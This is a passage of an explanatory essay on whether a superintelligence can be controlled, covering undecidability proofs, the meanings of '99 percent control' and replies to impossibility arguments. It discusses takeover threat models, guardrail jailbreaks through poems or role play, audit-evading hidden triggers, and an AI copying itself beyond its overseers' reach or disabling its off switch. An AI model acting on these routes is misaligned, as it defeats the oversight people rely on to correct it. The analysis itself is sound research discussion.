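# Whether a superintelligence can be controlled, and whether imperfect control is the same as none

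## What it means to control a superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, but researchers have argued for decades about whether people could keep control of it. Some hold that a machine far more capable than humanity would sooner or later escape any safeguard, so a safeguard that might fail is no better than none. Others reply that imperfect safeguards still lower the danger, that small risks need not add up to certain failure, or that engineers might make failure so unlikely that it hardly matters. Much of the disagreement depends on what "control" means and what it would mean to have 99 percent of it.

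### Superintelligence

The mathematician I.J. Good wrote in the 1960s about an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. A recent petition against building superintelligence, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, defines it in nearly the same way. *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (CBS News, 2026) quotes both, and also reports Max Tegmark of MIT saying that a large cluster of AIs would count if together they were smarter than all eight billion people. Both definitions cover persuading people, planning ahead and breaking into computers, which are the skills a system would need to evade its supervisors.

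In a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler objected that the standard definitions do not distinguish a system's capacity to learn from the competence it already has. The distinction matters for control because people might restrict what a very competent system goes on to learn.

As of late 2026, the companies that make the most capable AI systems say they are working towards superintelligence but have not reached it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said on 30 November that models cannot yet build their own successors without human help but may soon be able to (Reuters, published in Business Standard as *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, 2026). Some people inside these companies now warn about losing control, including leaders such as Alexandr Wang of Meta, whose post Common Dreams reported in November, and staff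 such as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. Sceptics such as Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, however, think today's systems are nowhere near human generality.

### Control and alignment

Control is the lasting ability of humans to direct, correct or stop a system, whatever the system itself would choose. In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) collected several dozen definitions of the control problem, one of which is how people could keep sufficient control "indefinitely" over entities more intelligent than themselves. People do not control a system that follows orders only while it agrees with them.

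Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of chatbots on human feedback and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, has described the opposite of control, an AI takeover. He uses the term to mean that AI systems decide what happens on Earth instead of humans, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). According to Inc. Russia's account of his views, people and state institutions could then no longer intervene effectively, and even the developers' attempts to stop the systems would fail.

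People might also keep the formal power to give orders while the system determines which orders they give. One participant in a forum discussion, *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?*, imagines a superintelligence that, without open coercion, gets humans to ask it to turn the universe into paper clips. The participant doubts that "control" means anything in such a case. A possible fix from the same discussion is to require that people make the decision with brains the AI has not deliberately tampered with. That seems right, but it is hard to apply because nobody has a clear way to distinguish tampering from very persuasive advice.

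Alignment concerns the system's own goals. A system is aligned when its goals lead it to act as people intend or would approve. Yampolskiy quotes a formal version from Gordon Worley. Take a set X of possible choices, a function U_H that scores each choice by how much humans value it, and a function U_A that does the same for the AI. The AI is aligned with humans over X if, for every pair of choices x and y in X,

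U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y).

In words, whenever people value y at least as highly as x, so does the AI. The definition doesn't allow for degrees of alignment, so an AI that reverses the human ranking of even one trivial pair is not aligned over X. Worley later added a requirement about evidence, that humans must know enough about the AI to believe it shares their values.

Control and alignment are separate properties. A hostile system is under control if its containment holds, even though it is unaligned. A benevolent system that nobody could stop is aligned but out of control, and the people living under it would do well for as long as its goals stayed good. Yampolskiy grants that losing control need not mean extinction, but it does mean that the superintelligence decides everything. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objects even to a pleasant life if, like a well-kept dog's,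 it is arranged by somebody else. "I don't want to be a Labrador," he said, in remarks reported in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* (2026).

The term "human control" also doesn't specify which humans have control. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in September 2026 that if companies managed to control superintelligences, the systems would be obedient to "a tiny handful of people".

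Yampolskiy defines the control problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". Without the condition about benefit, never switching the machine on would solve the problem. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. He reasons that anyone who could control that could control anything easier, and that people may have several attempts at the easier problems but only one at this. His example of the easiest case is a program that plays tic-tac-toe, which people can control completely because they can check its source code. Yampolskiy (2022) concludes in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled", a claim that is strongest for the hardest case. In the 2020 paper he left the easy and average cases to future work.

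### Limiting what a system can do, and shaping what it wants

Yampolskiy, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, divides methods of control into two kinds. Capability control limits what a system can do. Engineers confine the system to a closed computing environment, fit a shut-off mechanism, or set tripwires that halt it when it does something forbidden. Motivational control shapes the system's goals so that it would not try to cause harm even without any restraints.

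A restraint can work whatever the system's goals are, but only until the system finds a way around it, and a more capable system can find more ways. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that such restraints are temporary measures at best. A system with good goals would need little restraint, and the researchers Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, whom he quotes, consider the power to choose the system's goals humanity's one key advantage over a machine more intelligent than its designers. But designers probably have to build the goals in from the start, and a mistake could go unnoticed until the system is too capable to correct.

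Motivational control is mainly a route to alignment. It gives humans control in the strict sense only if the system's goals include leaving them in charge. A participant in the forum discussion thinks that a superintelligence with that goal could leave humans in charge, and that one without it would have reason to take over, because being in control helps with almost any other goal.

Developers can also choose not to build a system more capable than their safeguards can handle. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits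 on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### Four responses to "stop the car"

Even an obedient system has to interpret its orders, and Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by how much the machine interprets them. His example is a passenger in a self-driving car who says, "Please stop the car!"

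- Under explicit control the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway, because it takes the words almost literally.
- Under implicit control it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder.
- Under aligned control the car's software infers that the passenger probably wants a restroom, and the car pulls in at the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control the car waits for no order. It stops at a gym, because its software has calculated that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

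In *The Uncontrollability of AI*, a short version of his paper for general readers published in Daily Philosophy, Yampolskiy argues that every type of control on this list gives up something essential. Explicit control is unsafe because people give bad orders. Delegated control leaves people subject to the machine's decisions. Implicit and aligned control trade some control for some safety and guarantee neither. He concludes that humanity can be "protected or respected, but not both". He also does not think that merging humans with machines would help, because the human half would become a bottleneck and eventually drop out.

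The example shows a trade-off more clearly than a dilemma. A car that pulls over onto the shoulder keeps nearly all of the passenger's authority and safety, and people accept that compromise from taxi drivers every day. The list also leaves out how the car responds to a second order. If the passenger says "no, here" on the way to the rest stop, whether she has control in the sense defined above depends on whether the car obeys, not on how freely the software read her first request or whether the rest stop was a good idea. But Yampolskiy would not accept "nearly all", because he writes that "there is no such thing as partial safety" where human extinction is possible.

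### The all-or-nothing argument

That last claim leads to the all-or-nothing argument, the argument that any control that is less than certain has the same outcome as no control. It has the following steps.

1. Control is never certain. Whatever safeguards people use, some chance of failure remains.
2. The occasions for failure keep coming. The system goes on acting year after year, or there are many such systems.
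3. One failure is irreversible. It is a loss of control from which humanity cannot recover, unlike a recoverable failure, which leaves people able to repair the damage and learn.
4. So failure comes in the end, as it would have come with no safeguard.

Yampolskiy's paper offers some support for each premise. He thinks people can hope for "Safer AI" but never for AI that is 100 percent safe. He holds that several AIs are harder to make safe than one, and he quotes a "global" version of the control problem in which people must keep every advanced AI from escaping, because a single escape would pose a threat. He also says that humanity gets only one chance at the hardest case, which corresponds to the third premise.

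He quotes a passage from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, that sets a less demanding standard. Yudkowsky wrote that a proof that a self-improving AI could not keep its goals stable would have to rule out a "bounded low cumulative failure probability" over many rounds of self-modification. By this standard, a safe design need not be certain to work, as long as the chance of at least one failure across all the rounds stays small, however many rounds there are. Someone can therefore accept the first premise as it stands and still deny the conclusion.

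The conclusion also makes no distinction between a failure after ten years and a failure after ten million years, and a defender of imperfect safeguards may well insist on one.

### What "99 percent control" can mean

Suppose that someone claims 99 percent control over a superintelligence. The claim has at least four possible meanings.

- A 99 percent belief that a scheme works at all. For example, engineers are 99 percent sure that their training method gives a system stable and harmless goals.
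- A 1 percent hazard, where the hazard is the chance of irreversible failure in one period, decision or trial, given that none has happened before. For example, a containment system has a one in a hundred chance of failing each year.
- Control of 99 systems out of 100. For example, 99 systems shut down when told to and one does not.
- Control over 99 percent of what a system does. For example, a system follows every instruction except the instruction to let people replace it.

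"Ninety-nine percent control" can mean several things. If it means a 99 percent chance that the engineers' method works permanently, with any failure coming at the outset, the chance of a century without failure is also 99 percent. If it means a 1 percent chance of failure each year, that chance falls to about 37 percent (0.99^100). If it means that 99 out of 100 systems are under control, one is already loose, and the outcome depends on what it can do while people still control the others. Control over 99 percent of a system's behaviour is not a probability, and its value depends on which 1 percent is missing. Ignoring requests about punctuation would be a nuisance, but refusing to be replaced would prevent people from correcting the system when correction matters most.

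Published estimates do not always make clear which meaning is intended. Tobias Baumann, whom Yampolskiy quotes, put the probability that alignment succeeds at about 90 percent, or about 80 percent after allowing for the views of other thoughtful people. Christiano instead estimated the risk over fixed periods. According to Inc. Russia, in September 2026 he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three, and he presented these as personal judgements. A steady hazard of 4 percent a year would give about 11.5 percent over three years, so his figures imply that the hazard rises to roughly 6 percent in each of the later two years. Another forecaster could reach the same 15 percent by being 85 percent confident that the present path is permanently safe and expecting disaster within three years if it is not. The two would agree on the total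 risk up to 2029 but could disagree entirely about the risk after that.

Such estimates also depend on what people do in the meantime. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that in November Christiano compared the chance of a takeover to a coin toss if laboratories build as fast as they can and nobody intervenes.

Much of the dispute over imperfect control comes from switching between the four meanings. Suppose an engineer says she is 99 percent confident in her scheme, and a critic answers that a 1 percent risk, repeated often enough, makes disaster nearly certain. The critic has treated her doubt about a single fact as a risk that recurs every year. The opposite mistake occurs when a company announces that its monitor catches 99 percent of escape attempts and the public takes this to mean that the system is 99 percent safe, although a system that makes a thousand attempts would be expected to succeed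 about ten times. Yampolskiy also switches between meanings. He seems to be talking about the chance of failure when he denies that AI can be 100 percent safe, but when he writes that "partial control is insufficient in most cases" he has just been discussing control of some types in some situations.

The second premise of the all-or-nothing argument holds only if the hazard recurs or there are many systems, any one of which could do irreversible harm. Capability control fits this pattern fairly well, since a confined system can test its restraints every day. Alignment fits it less well, because if the designers gave the system the right goals and those goals stay fixed, running it for longer adds no new danger from that source. But if the goals can drift each time the system modifies itself, each modification is another chance for them to go wrong.

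## The case that control is impossible in principle

The all-or-nothing argument starts from the premise that control is never certain. Nobody has tried to control a superintelligence, so experience cannot establish the premise, and several researchers have looked for a proof instead. Most of their proofs use computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what computer programs can and cannot compute, and build on a 1936 result about whether programs stop.

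### The halting problem

Some programs finish, such as one that counts down from ten and stops, and others run for ever, such as one that keeps adding one to a number. It can be hard to tell whether a program will finish. For example, a program could check the even numbers from four upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Anyone who could tell whether it stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have not proved or disproved in more than 250 years. Running the program may not help, because a program that has run for a year could still stop tomorrow.

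The halting problem is to find one procedure that can always determine correctly, in a finite time, whether any given program will stop on any given input. Alan Turing proved that no such procedure exists.

1. Suppose there is such a procedure, Halt(P, x), which returns "stops" or "runs for ever" for any program P and input x.
2. Use it to write a new program, Contrary. Given the text of a program P, Contrary computes Halt(P, P), which predicts what P does when its input is its own text. If the result is "stops", Contrary enters an endless loop. If the result is "runs for ever", Contrary stops.
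3. Now run Contrary on its own text. If Halt predicts that it stops, it loops. If Halt predicts that it loops, it stops. Halt is wrong either way, so it was not a procedure that is always right.

The halting problem is therefore undecidable, which means that no single procedure can correctly determine whether every program halts. Particular cases can still be easy, as the countdown is. Turing's proof concerns an idealised computer with unlimited memory, called a Turing machine. A universal Turing machine can run any program written for any other Turing machine.

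### From halting to harm

In a 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied Turing's result to superintelligence. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published their peer-reviewed version in 2021 under the same title, with the same proof and some added qualifications.

"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained: Lessons from Computability Theory" models a superintelligence as a program R that receives a description D of the state of the world and acts on the world through its output. The machine is "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure Harm(R, D) that returns true if running R on D would harm people and false otherwise. Harm must run in isolation, because the test itself must not hurt people. The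 proof that no such procedure exists has five steps.

1. Suppose Harm exists and is right about every program and every input.
2. Take any program T and any input I, and ask whether T stops on I.
3. Write a two-line program, HaltHarm. Its first line runs T on I, cut off from the outside world. Its second line runs HarmHumans, a routine that certainly harms people and takes a finite time.
4. HaltHarm reaches its second line only if T stops. T cannot hurt anyone while it is cut off from the world, so HaltHarm harms people if T stops and harms nobody if T runs for ever.
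5. Applying Harm to HaltHarm therefore reveals whether T stops. This would work for every T and I, so it would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, Harm does not exist.

The proof does not require anyone to run HaltHarm, a program that runs another program and harms people if that program halts. To extend the result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine can simulate a universal Turing machine, that its input can include any program, and that its language contains at least one operation that harms people. Under these assumptions, no single algorithm solves the containment problem in every case.

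The proof does not depend on intelligence. HaltHarm can be a very simple program, and the theorem applies equally to the apps on a phone. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that nobody can prove that opening an app will not set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, yet people open apps all day and feel safe. The researchers doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but they accept that computability theory cannot settle the matter.

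A lot depends on the words "lets it act otherwise" in the definition. A guard that blocks every program never lets a harmful one through. Nor does a guard that admits only programs that come with a correct proof of harmlessness. Both guards make mistakes, since they turn away some harmless programs, but all their mistakes are false alarms. The theorem rules out a guard that never errs in either direction and leaves these two untouched. (The first is useless, of course, and the second is useful only if enough good programs have proofs.)

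Unlike the preprint, the 2021 version also states that in practice people would, at best, have to live with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when they judge whether a machine is harmful. That supports the premise that control is never certain, but a defender of imperfect safeguards would accept an error rate that can be made as small as they like.

### Rice's theorem

The same proof works for properties other than harm. If the second line of HaltHarm printed the word "yes", the same steps would show that no procedure can determine which programs ever print "yes". In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that every property of what a program computes is undecidable, provided that some programs have the property and some lack it. His theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than a hundred lines, which anyone can check by counting.

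The proof reuses the two-line trick. If a program running silently for ever would lack some property, and a program Q has it, we can build a program that first runs T on I and then behaves exactly like Q. This new program has the property exactly when T stops, so a test for the property would again solve the halting problem. If the silent program has the property, as with "never prints an insult", the trick works with a program Q that lacks it.

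If people could define "harmless", "aligned" or "accepts correction" precisely in terms of a program's outputs, Rice's theorem would apply to each. Even a perfect definition of human values would therefore not produce a test for alignment that works on every program. Alfonseca and colleagues add that the theorem also applies to "superintelligent", so people might not know when the first superintelligence had arrived.

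### What newer papers add

Turing's and Rice's theorems leave open how hard it is to judge a system of limited size. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, a preprint, argues that judging such a system is hopeless too. Yao begins with a paradox. People use machine learning because they cannot write down all the rules for acting well in the world, but teaching a machine those rules by example would require examples that cover them all. Yao then presents five mathematical "pillars", which hold that safe systems are too rare to find, too hard to check, impossible to learn from available data, too complicated to store, and in conflict with training for capability. Yao assumes that the systems can fit any pattern of yes-or-no outputs on a large set of inputs, that "safe" means never catastrophic on any input, and that society's tolerance for error shrinks towards zero as AI becomes more capable.

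The pillar about checking is closest to the older proofs. Yao argues that verifying a system's safety is "coNP-complete". For problems in this class, a counterexample quickly proves that the answer is "no", but nobody knows a fast general way to confirm a "yes". The proof turns a logical formula into a system that is safe exactly when the formula is true for all values of its variables. A fast test for safety would therefore also be a fast test for whether such formulas are always true, which most computer scientists think doesn't exist. These problems are still decidable, because an exhaustive search would settle them, and only the hardest cases need take that long.

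Yao replies that with advanced AI the hardest cases are the ones that matter, because a powerful optimiser searches for them. This is a good reason to worry about the worst input to a given system, but designers still don't have to build the system that is hardest to check.

The claim about rarity is weaker. Yao argues that the safe settings of a common type of neural network have zero volume among all its possible settings, so training would almost surely miss them. The argument assumes conditions under which a small change to the settings can always make a safe network unsafe. Some designs do not meet those conditions, such as a system whose fixed last step replaces every forbidden output with a harmless one, which is safe at every setting. Yao also calculates that if exactly one function of four yes-or-no inputs counts as safe, it is one among 65,536. But the function that adds two numbers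 correctly is just as rare among its alternatives, and programmers do not find it by random search. In Yao's simulation of 50,000 randomly drawn simple policies, 0.372 percent had a hazard below 1 percent. That standard is looser than the theorem's, but random search alone would meet it about once in 270 draws.

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology considers the guardrails that block forbidden requests to a chatbot. The manuscript is laid out like a journal article but names no journal, so it may not have been peer reviewed. It adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, according to which any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The paper uses Gregory Chaitin's version, which concerns statements of the form "every program that prints the text x is longer than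 n". Such statements are true of many texts. But if a checker could prove one for a large n, a short program could search for the first proof and print the text, which would make the statement false.

There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding a harmless opening. Vassilev therefore applies Chaitin's argument to them and concludes that some forbidden prompts will get past any guardrail. This does not follow. The checker cannot prove how far a prompt can be compressed, but a filter can block the prompt without knowing that. For example, a filter that refuses every prompt lets no forbidden one through. Vassilev makes a better case with examples of attacks that work through ambiguity, such as requests hidden in poems, role play or drawings made of keyboard characters. Vassilev also notes that the proof does not show attackers how to find prompts that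 work, so defenders can keep adding rules.

Real computers have finite memory, so undecidability seems not to apply to them. A machine with M bits of memory has 2^M possible states, and someone could in principle check them all. In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) agrees that exhaustive search would settle the question for a single fixed machine, but argues that in the worst case it would take impossibly long. Chess is also finite, but it has around 10^44 positions, too many for anyone to examine.

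For all finite machines together, Gumbau Mezquita uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which is the halting problem in another form. A computation can be drawn as a grid, with time along one side and memory cells along the other. A finite grid that ends with the program stopping exists only if the program stops. So no procedure can decide, for every description of such a grid, whether some finite grid fits it, and he concludes that no procedure can certify a safety property across all possible finite hardware.

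But nobody needs a guarantee for all possible finite hardware. A data centre has a fixed amount of memory, which can hold only finitely many configurations, so the obstacle is the length of the search rather than undecidability. Designers can shorten the search by choosing a system that is simple to analyse.

### One program with a proof

All these theorems concern a checker that must judge any program it receives, but a designer can choose which program to build. Every checker misjudges at least one program, but it does not follow that there is a program nobody can be sure about.

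The tic-tac-toe program that Yampolskiy accepts as fully controllable is a simple example. A game has at most nine moves, so the players can fill the board in at most 362,880 orders, and a laptop can check the program's move in every one. HaltHarm with its second line deleted is another example. It harms nobody whatever T does, so it is provably safe even if no one can tell whether T stops. The proof of undecidability itself assumes that a computation cut off from the world is harmless.

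Mathematicians also sometimes settle hard individual cases. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of their problem with "busy beavers". A busy beaver is the Turing machine that writes the most symbols among those of a given size that start with blank memory and eventually stop. No general method identifies them. In 2021 the best known machine with five internal states wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The general problem remains undecidable, and larger machines will keep requiring new methods.

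Melo, Máximo and colleagues set out the reply most fully in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025). They accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but argue that designers can build infinitely many systems that are certain to have a desired property. To do this, designers start from a finite set of components proved to have the property and combine them only in ways that preserve it.

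The first desired property is that the system always stops. An ordinary neural network does, because it turns an input into an output through a fixed number of operations such as additions and multiplications. Once a system is certain to stop, designers can add a filter that uses a "judge" function J(i, o), which returns true when output o is acceptable for input i. The filter runs the judge on each output and substitutes a harmless stock answer whenever the result is false. The combined system then satisfies the judge on every input, so nobody has to test the inputs one by one. Testing them all would be infeasible, because an input of only 300 bits, about as long as a short phrase, has more possible values than the observable universe has atoms.

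This answers the theorems, but it assumes a good judge. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining one is the main practical difficulty, and that a system guaranteed to stop is not necessarily aligned. Many AI systems also now work as agents, which call a network repeatedly and act between calls. The judge assesses each output separately, but a series of acceptable outputs may add up to something unacceptable. The loop of calls may also never end. Melo and colleagues suggest adding a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps, or a penalty for elapsed time that eventually outweighs any reward for continuing. The penalty works only if the system actually pursues the goal that includes it. The counter does not depend on the system's goals, but an agent can still do a lot of harm before it reaches the limit, or start another program that has no counter.

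Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected this kind of answer. They argue that existing methods of proof work only for narrow classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty cannot be so narrow. Their objection has a mathematical basis, which applies even to a single machine. If a fixed machine can run any program it finds in its input, no procedure can predict its behaviour on every input. But a machine that can run any program can still be limited in what it does. If its only output is a number between one and ten, people know what range its outputs will fall in. Such limits make a machine less useful, though, and the more it can do in the world, the more a proof about its actions has to cover.

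Nobody has yet produced a superintelligence that is proven to be controllable, or proved that one cannot exist. Yampolskiy stresses that nobody has rigorously shown the control problem to be solvable, and thinks researchers should do so before they invest in solutions. He also quotes Yudkowsky's warning against being too quick to call safe AI impossible. That claim covers every design anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it.

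### Systems that learn and change themselves

Today's most capable systems are neural networks, which are not assembled from proven parts. Developers train them by adjusting a vast number of numerical settings until their outputs score well, and no one writes down the resulting rules. A system that improved itself would move even further from anything its designers had checked. Melo and colleagues concede that training on human feedback gives no provable guarantee. They want researchers to develop new architectures and do not claim to have a proof for existing ones.

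This objection describes current practice correctly, but it no longer rests on undecidability. Rice's theorem implies that no tool can return a correct verdict on every network, but not that any particular trained network lacks a proof of safety. If nobody can prove today's large networks safe, it is because they are large and poorly understood, and research might change that.

Developers test their systems instead, but passing every test doesn't prove that a system is safe. Gumbau Mezquita describes a series of systems in which version t behaves correctly on inputs 0 to t and wrongly on every later input. The testers of version t try only inputs 0 to t, so every version passes all its tests despite being unsafe. Yao makes the same point about audits with a system whose hidden trigger lies outside the audited inputs. Neither construction shows that such systems are likely to arise by accident.

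Gumbau Mezquita also models self-modification as a rule that turns each version of a system into the next. He uses Rice's theorem to prove that no procedure can decide, for every version, whether the next step leaves the system's safety status unchanged. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate, and that such a system is no longer general.

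The theorem applies only to rules of change that turn at least one safe system into an unsafe one, which weakens this conclusion. Suppose instead that a system may adopt a new version only after a fixed checker has verified a proof that the new version is safe and keeps the same checker. If the first version is safe and the proofs are sound, then every later version is safe, however much the system changes. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting changes in this way can put a system outside his theorem, but warns that the system must then forgo safe improvements whose proofs are too complex. He also states that his results do not show that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe. A later section on verified design discusses whether anyone could build such a checker for a powerful AI.

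He doubts that a more capable AI could do the checking, because a supervisor able to follow everything the system does would itself need a supervisor, and so on without end. This is a problem for supervisors that must understand the whole system. But checking a finished proof is far easier than finding one, and a small, unchanging program can do it.

Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* uses a story to explain a subtler difficulty, which follows from Martin Löb's theorem. An AI called Deep Thought 1 acts only when it can prove that the consequences will be good, and it has to design a more powerful successor. It would like to prove that whatever its successor proves is true. Löb's theorem implies that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can already prove S. To vouch for its own reasoning, a system would have to prove that conditional for every statement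 S, and it could then prove every statement, including the false ones. So Deep Thought 1 cannot prove that everything its successor proves is true if the successor reasons by the same rules or stronger ones.

Haider infers that no containment can be foolproof, although the paper still recommends imperfect containment. The inference goes too far, because Deep Thought 1 might be able to prove something narrower, such as that its successor can act only through a filter the successor cannot change. Löb's theorem also limits what a system can prove about its own rules, but it does not prevent people outside the system from trusting those rules, just as mathematicians trust arithmetic without having proved its consistency by arithmetic alone.

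### Predicting a more intelligent mind

A more intuitive argument needs none of this mathematics. If people could predict every decision of a superintelligence, they could make the same decisions themselves, and the machine would not be more intelligent than they are. So they cannot predict all its decisions, and they cannot control what they cannot predict. *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, a draft philosophy paper by Rudnick (2019), cites a similar "law" by the historian of technology George Dyson, which holds that no system is both simple enough to understand and complicated enough to be intelligent. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) in *PNAS Nexus*, gives the idea a formal basis. It uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that sufficiently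 powerful AI will behave in "irreducible" ways, meaning that there is no shortcut for working out what the system will do before it does it.

The usual reply, illustrated with chess, is that people can predict how a process will end without predicting each step. An amateur playing a strong engine cannot predict its next move, because if he could, he would play as well as it does. But he can predict with great confidence that the engine will win.

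This reply is sound but less reassuring than it seems. The amateur can predict the result because he knows the engine's goal. Similarly, people who knew that a superintelligence had good goals could predict a good outcome without following its plans. If they knew its goals were bad, they could predict that they would lose, and if they did not know its goals, they could predict very little. So the chess example shows that people do not need detailed predictions if they already have good evidence of alignment.

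People can also predict limits. Nobody knows which move the engine will make, but it will be a legal one, because the software accepts no others. Haider defines complete control as the ability to predict all of an AI's actions and to ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible situation. But control does not require predicting every action. An employer can dismiss an accountant without being able to predict a single entry in the books, as long as the employer can predict that the accountant will lose access to the accounts when told to leave. For a superintelligence, people would need to predict that the off switch will still work when somebody presses it. That requires knowing much less about the machine than predicting its every move would, but a hostile machine would try to stop the switch from working.

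### The law of requisite variety

In the 1950s, W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), proposed the law of requisite variety, which states that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the different disturbances it faces. In the simplest case, there are D possible disturbances and R possible responses, and under any given response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. At least D/R different outcomes then remain possible, however well the regulator chooses. With 1,000 disturbances and 10 responses, it cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below 100.

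The law seems to imply that people could never hold a superintelligence to exactly the outcome they want, because it could do far more things than they have ways of responding to. But they may not need that much control, since keeping a system within safe limits takes less than steering everything it does. If people would accept any of 200 outcomes, the law does not rule out confining the machine to 100 of those.

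The assumption about different outcomes also fails for many safeguards, because one response can cancel a huge variety of disturbances. A locked door stays shut however it is pushed, and cutting a computer's power ends whatever it was computing. For each thing the machine might do, people need at least one available response that leads to a safe outcome. A superintelligence could defeat them by finding a single action for which they have no such response, such as moving a copy of itself to a computer whose power they cannot cut, but the law does not determine whether it could find one.

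### Uncontrollable by definition

Rudnick thinks the meaning of "superintelligence" makes the control problem logically impossible to solve, so the question needs no investigation of the world. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human. Solving the control problem means limiting what it can do, and in his view whoever does that must be at least as intelligent as it is. So if a human solved the problem, that human would be at least as intelligent as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

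Rudnick's argument depends almost entirely on the claim that only an equal or greater intelligence can limit a superintelligence. The claim is false as a general rule about minds, and Rudnick gives a counterexample himself. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* is less intelligent than the ants it infects, but it controls them, making them climb and bite onto a leaf, where it grows out of their bodies. It seems to do this through their muscles, not their brains. Rudnick answers that his premise concerns only superintelligences, so examples about ants do not refute it.

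That restriction avoids the counterexample but makes the premise much less persuasive. The premise becomes the claim that nothing less intelligent than a superintelligence can limit one. Combined with the definition of superintelligence, this is the conclusion that humans cannot limit one, so anyone who doubted the conclusion would have the same doubts about the premise. The premise also looks false as it stands, because it covers limiting a machine in any way. Engineers who decide how much memory a superintelligence runs on limit what it can do, and they do not need to be more intelligent than it to do so. A superintelligence is defined by how well it thinks, and one with no connection to the outside world may have very little power.

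Haider, following Yampolskiy, also argues from meaning alone that no machine can follow every order. If someone orders a machine to "disobey this order", it disobeys by obeying, and vice versa. The conclusion is true, but control does not require a machine to follow contradictory orders. A pilot can control an aircraft without being able to make it climb and descend at the same moment.

Rudnick also cites a more concrete argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a digital mind could store copies of itself in many places, leaving people no way to imprison it or punish it for breaking a promise. Whether it could do this depends on whether it can get access to other computers, who guards them, and whether people find the copies in time, none of which follows from the definition of superintelligence.

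## The case that imperfect control is the same as none

The theorems about undecidability imply that people may be able to reduce the error rate but cannot eliminate it. Engineers usually accept some errors, and nobody expects a bridge or a bank to be perfectly safe. Yampolskiy has argued for a decade that superintelligence is the exception, because any error rate above zero eventually leads to the same outcome as having no control.

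### From cybersecurity to the perpetual safety machine

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) argues that a cybersecurity team can aim to reduce the number of successful attacks, but an AI safety team has to aim for zero. When hackers break into a company's computers, the damage is usually tolerable. They may get only some of the data, and the company can repair the hole and do better next time. According to the paper, people either have a safe and controlled superintelligence or they don't, and everyone could lose everything after a single failure.

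The paper then argues that zero failures is unachievable. It lists AI failures since 1959, such as an early-warning system that falsely reported a nuclear attack in 1983 and a patrol robot that ran into a child in 2016, and generalises that an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X. A "Fundamental Theorem of Security" extends this to every safeguard, holding that any that has not yet failed eventually will. People have picked locks, escaped from the most secure prisons and robbed bank vaults. Thousands of years of education, law and religion have not made human beings reliably safe.

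The claim that every safeguard will fail if it stays in use long enough is a generalisation from history, not a theorem. The history shows only that every kind of safeguard has failed somewhere. Thieves have picked locks, for example, but most locks are never picked. No observation could disprove the claim either, because a safeguard that has worked so far might still fail later. Yampolskiy could reply that one failure somewhere is enough if the world contains many superintelligences and each of them could destroy it. That is fair, but it adds an assumption about how many there will be.

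Four years later, Yampolskiy claimed that "there is no such thing as partial safety." He first argues that society will not forgive a machine's mistakes, even if it makes fewer than a person would, and that people will demand more of systems as they become able to do more damage. When the damage could be human extinction, he sees nothing between safe and unsafe.

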